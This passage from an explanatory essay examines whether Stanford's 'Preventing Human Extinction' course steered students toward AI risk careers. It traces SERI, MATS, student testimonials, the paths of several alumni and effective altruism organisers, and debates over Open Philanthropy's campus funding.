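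MATS is now an independent nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2026 programme was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. It added an autumn round that year, and the call for applications, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, lists 527 alumni. MATS says that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. But MATS chose people who already wanted to do this work, and some of them would have entered the field without it.

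The class contributed to MATS only through SERI. It brought Luby and Edwards to Open Philanthropy's attention and helped them win the grants that established SERI, which was then the first to host MATS. MATS's mentors and most of its applicants came from elsewhere. MATS also served people later in their education. In summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues found that 88% of scholars already had at least a bachelor's degree. The same organisers and funder might well have started a similar programme without SERI, although probably later or under another name.

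### SERI in 2026

SERI's meetings since 2023 have covered all four threats in the class and how they affect one another. SERI called its 2023 conference "Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades", and its other projects include a study of cascading risks, according to the *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference*. The 2025 symposium was about risks that arise where global problems meet, and about policies to reduce them.

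On 3 April 2026, SERI held a one-day symposium on emerging technologies and existential risk. In-person registration filled up in advance. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* lists eight sessions between the opening and closing remarks, totalling 315 minutes. Two sessions, totalling 90 minutes (29% of the time), had AI in the title. Including Stuart Russell's half-hour talk on emerging technology raises the share to 38%. Defence against biological threats had 75 minutes. In the 2020 class, about a tenth of the lectures were on AI.

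Of the two AI sessions, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, spoke in the one on geopolitics, and the political theorist Rob Reich spoke in the one on AI's effects on society. Neither session's title mentions misaligned AI. Russell, who has written at length about how humans could lose control of AI, was the speaker most likely to have discussed misalignment.

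## What students made of it, and whether it led them to AI risk work

Comments on the class or its subject from only five students appear to be in print, four from 2020 and one from 2026. They are favourable or at least friendly, and only one student mentioned AI. Among people who were at Stanford in those years, the one with the clearest career in AI risk entered the field through the campus effective altruism club.

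### What students said

Rashid Al-Abri, a first-year student from Al Buraimi in Oman, was one of a few hundred students still living on campus after COVID-19 closed most of it in spring 2020. He could not go home. According to Stanford University, the class on threats to human existence was unexpectedly one of the most impactful of his first year. He now noticed "the same cognitive biases I learned about in class" as he scrolled through social media, and he thought differently about climate change and nuclear catastrophe. His classmate Brooke Swain said the pandemic saved class time because nobody had to prove that the threat existed, so students could discuss policy and why people fail to engage.

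Two others spoke to The Stanford Daily that June. Henry Bradley called COVID-19 a test of preparedness for a much deadlier pandemic, "and we failed miserably". Vinjai Vale wrote that dwelling only on the problems could be depressing, and that he drew hope from thinking about solutions.

The 2026 comment is from Josie Landreth, who heard Luke Kemp speak in Luby's lecture that April. She told Stanford University that the discussion and her autumn course on the purpose of college had made her question things she had assumed she needed, especially habits that contribute to climate change. Edwards had argued in 2020 that changing individual habits achieves little unless infrastructure changes too, so Landreth may have taken more from the extinction course's material on personal responsibility than from his.

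Stanford's own news office published the comments of four of these five students, and a university is unlikely to print complaints about a class it is promoting. The Stanford Daily is run by students, but its article was part of a series on how classes were coping with COVID-19, not a review of the course. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the former president of Stanford Effective Altruism, described the reaction as "quite positive" in *Kuhan Jeyapragasan effective altruism university groups*, an 80,000 Hours interview from about 2022. He based this on the high enrolment, and by then he worked full time for SERI, which the course's two teachers directed.

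No independent student review of the class is known. The closest thing is an attack on COLLEGE, the whole first-year requirement. In early 2025, The Stanford Review's *We Must Do Better Than COLLEGE* called for Stanford to go "back to the drawing board", and its author claimed to speak for most students. Such a general complaint is little evidence about Luby's teaching.

### Vale and Ma

Vale gave the best direct evidence that the class interested anyone in AI risk. He was in his second year by spring 2020, and he told Stanford University that taking the class in his first year had led to his interest in the technical and regulatory problems of AI. So he must have been in the first group of students, in 2019.

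He already knew something about AI by then. According to *Vinjai Vale*, a profile on The Org, a website that compiles company staff lists, he had been a research intern in 2018 at Helm.ai, which makes software for self-driving cars. The class may still have turned his attention to what could go wrong with AI.

The year after the class, he helped found SERI. As its programme director, he worked on strategy, coordinated the research fellowships and helped organise conferences. He later worked as a machine learning engineer at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He also built cryptocurrency datasets for another company, interned at a trading firm and took a master's degree in AI. Since 2022 he has been a product engineer at Watershed, whose software helps companies measure and cut their carbon emissions.

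Vale worked on existential risk for a time, probably partly because of the class, but he did not make a career of AI risk. He may have had more effect through the students who joined SERI's fellowships while he was running them, though nobody appears to have traced what they did next.

Zixian Ma, who wrote a term paper on misaligned AI, stayed in AI. Ma took two computer science degrees at Stanford and did research there with Fei-Fei Li, a leading figure in computer vision. After an internship at Google Research and a period at Meta, Ma began a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2023. Ma studies AI agents that work with images as well as text, and how people and AI systems collaborate. Some work on collaboration could make AI easier to supervise, but Ma's professional page does not present the research that way and mentions neither misaligned AI nor existential risk. The page is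 short, though, so it is weak evidence of what Ma worries about.

Ma's reason for choosing the topic is also hard to know. In 2020, students writing about AI had to start their papers before Luby's lectures on it, so choosing the topic would suggest an existing interest. But Ma, like Vale and Bradley, was in the class of 2022 and so probably took the course in 2019, when the lectures and deadlines may have come in a different order. Ma could have picked the topic after hearing Luby speak about it.

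### Mukobi and the effective altruism club

Gabriel Mukobi founded Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), a student group that prepares people to work on AI risk. His profile dates his undergraduate studies from 2018, so he was a first-year student when Luby and Edwards first taught the class and could have taken it. But a July 2023 Washington Post report, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, gives a different account of how he came to AI and does not mention his taking the class.

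According to that report, Mukobi first heard the theory that AI could wipe out humanity while on a gap year during the pandemic, and he found it hard to believe. His cause at the time was animal welfare. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 AI was improving so fast that the warnings seemed prescient to him.

In the year before SAIA began, the club invited more AI researchers to its Monday dinners, held retreats on alignment and ran a reading group on AI safety, according to *The Tree of Life* (2022), Mukobi's plan for SAIA. An email advertising an AI speaker brought students to the dinners whom the organisers had never met, including some who had heard of the club's introductory programme and decided not to apply. Some members complained that the club seemed to be only about AI. In spring 2022 the organisers decided to split off a separate group, which could recruit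 people who cared about AI but not about effective altruism.

Mukobi drew his plan as a tree:

1. The soil was the whole student body. SAIA would reach it through mailing lists, other student groups and short talks at the start of professors' classes, then offer free food and books at an introductory session.
2. The roots were reading groups, where students learned the main ideas and many would discover that the work was not for them.
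3. The trunk was for those who remained. They would get regular one-to-one meetings, weekly work sessions and help in finding a job.
4. The branches were people already working in the field, who would advise students and tell them about openings.

He later noted that the group had departed a good deal from parts of the plan in its first year. Even so, about 100 students had completed its discussion programmes by mid-2023, roughly as many as took Preventing Human Extinction in a single spring. Students could also earn course credit for SAIA's seminar.

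The plan helps explain why a lecture course might interest students in AI risk without leading many of them to work on it. Mukobi saw "a big gap" in the effective altruism club between members who thought AI was the most pressing problem and those who felt they had the skills and opportunities to do anything about it. Two introductory lectures could persuade a student that AI was the most pressing problem, but most of Mukobi's tree was meant to help people get from that belief to a job.

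Mukobi himself went on to work on AI risk. By 2024, he was a research fellow at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and was about to start a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. He was studying how to test and secure language models and prevent their misuse. The class may have helped him indirectly, through SERI. He had hoped to place SAIA under SERI and benefit from its reputation, and he later co-wrote a paper with several people, including Max Lamparth, who teaches SERI's introduction to AI safety.

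Jeyapragasan's route had even less to do with the class, because he arrived at Stanford in 2015, four years before it existed. He planned to become a doctor, but throughout his first year he suspected that medicine was not the best way to help people. The following summer he searched online for something like "most impactful careers" and found 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement. He went to a few club meetings, felt intimidated by how much the others knew, and was only loosely involved for about three years. A retreat for organisers in 2019 changed this. He could attend only because another member had dropped out, and he heard there about a grant that would pay him to run the club for 20 hours a week.

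He thought university students were unusually open to changing their plans because so many were still working out their values and were "really starved for good advice" about careers. Students stayed with a group if it helped them with those plans or gave them friends. He said that existential risk was hard to enter because it had nothing like the internships and interview guides that exist for software engineers, and that SERI's summer fellowship was partly an attempt to fix that. On his view, then, a student who left Luby's class convinced of the danger still needed someone to show them what to do next.

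Jeyapragasan, who posts on an effective altruism forum as kuhanj, later announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports AI safety work around Harvard and MIT. By March 2026, he described his work on his forum profile as strengthening democracy and building the effective altruism community.

### Where Luby and Edwards differed

Neither teacher pushed students towards AI above all else, and the two disagreed about how much people should worry about it. Luby already took the danger seriously before the first class. The Meetup notice for his public lecture in February 2019 listed "cheap autonomous weapons" and "artificial super-intelligence" as separate ways humans could go extinct by 2100. The students whose worry about superintelligence surprised Edwards may have arrived with it or got it from Luby.

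Luby's paperclip example shows why a machine might destroy people without hating them, but Edwards doubted that the machine would have the means. Someone could accept that an AI might have a disastrous goal and still think, as Edwards did, that humans would be able to stop it.

In 2023, Edwards predicted that there would be "too many humans in the loop" for 20 or 30 years. That forecast runs out between 2043 and 2053, when the students he was teaching would be in their forties or younger. It gives a reason to rank climate change above AI for now, as he did. But the course covers threats over the next hundred years, and his forecast does not rule out AI causing extinction within that time.

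By late 2026, many people were letting AI agents write and run software without checking each step. AI systems already act alone more than Edwards's phrase suggests, though this is very far from seizing the world's computers.

### Donors on campus

The Washington Post report was mainly about money. Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on preparing people to work against rogue AI, according to the Anchorage Daily News, and AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half. A new fellowship paid undergraduate leaders as much as $80,000 a year, with $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses.

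Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, said "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other AI ethicists argued that the movement drew attention away from people AI was already harming, such as mortgage applicants judged by racist algorithms and artists whose work companies had used without paying. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected that such fears would slow the technology down.

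Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, agreed that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response. But he said it and the more speculative dangers had the same cause, AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. The foundation had paid for work on the speculative dangers because few others would, just as it had paid for work on pandemics before COVID-19.

Levine's answer works for only some of the harms. A lender may not intend its software to discriminate, but companies that train models on artists' work and governments that use AI for surveillance do so deliberately. Research on making AI follow its makers' intentions would not help the people harmed by these deliberate uses. His point about neglect is stronger, but it justified the spending best when few people were paying attention to AI risk, and that had changed by the time he made it.

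Edwards had a different complaint, about how the movement checks its ideas. He found the writing on its online forums "really readable" and saw that authors revised their posts in response to comments, much as they would after peer review, but the commenters did not have to be experts. He called the result "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Mukobi's plan partly supports this, since he wrote that SAIA would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. Edwards was pleased that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in the computer science department as "a regular Stanford class".

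His own initiative had taken more than $1.5 million from the same foundation, so he was part of the arrangement himself. But the criticism doesn't fit Preventing Human Extinction well. Stanford offered the course before Open Philanthropy gave the teachers any money, professors taught it as a for-credit course, and AI was only a small part of it.

### Testing the claim that the class made a difference

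No published data show how many former students went into AI risk work. Nobody appears to have surveyed them, and Founders Pledge gave no count when it recommended SERI to donors. About 200 students took the class in its first two years, and Vale is the only one on record as saying it got him interested in AI. There could well be others, since reporters spoke to only a handful of students.

Even a long list of former students working in AI safety would not show that the class led them there, because students chose it from among several and those already worried about AI had more reason to choose it. Vale's internship at Helm.ai shows how early an interest in the technology can begin. The influence of the class is also hard to separate from that of the effective altruism club, which was on campus before the class began. Jeyapragasan told The Stanford Daily that preventing extinction followed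 naturally from effective altruist ideas. By June 2020 former students and club members were working together in SERI, so anyone who went from the class to SERI would have met both influences within about a year.

The later years are even harder to judge because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mukobi heard students discussing AI safety in the halls of the computer science building in May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. Students who took the class that spring or later would probably have come across the argument anyway. The students of 2019 to 2022 are therefore the best ones to ask, and most have had time to graduate and choose a first job.

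If those students did change direction, most of them may have chosen problems other than AI. Al-Abri spoke of climate change and nuclear catastrophe, Bradley spoke of pandemics, and Landreth spoke of her own effect on the climate. Most early applicants to SERI's fellowship proposed work on climate change, and Vale now works for a climate software company.

Stanford may already hold records that could help show whether the course led students to AI risk work. First-year students state their preferences among the spring courses, so if Preventing Human Extinction is oversubscribed, some who ask for it will end up in another course. If the university filled the places more or less at random, comparing the later careers of applicants who got in with those of applicants who didn't would remove much of the self-selection bias. Because so few people from any one class go into AI risk work, the comparison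 would probably need several years of students to show a difference.
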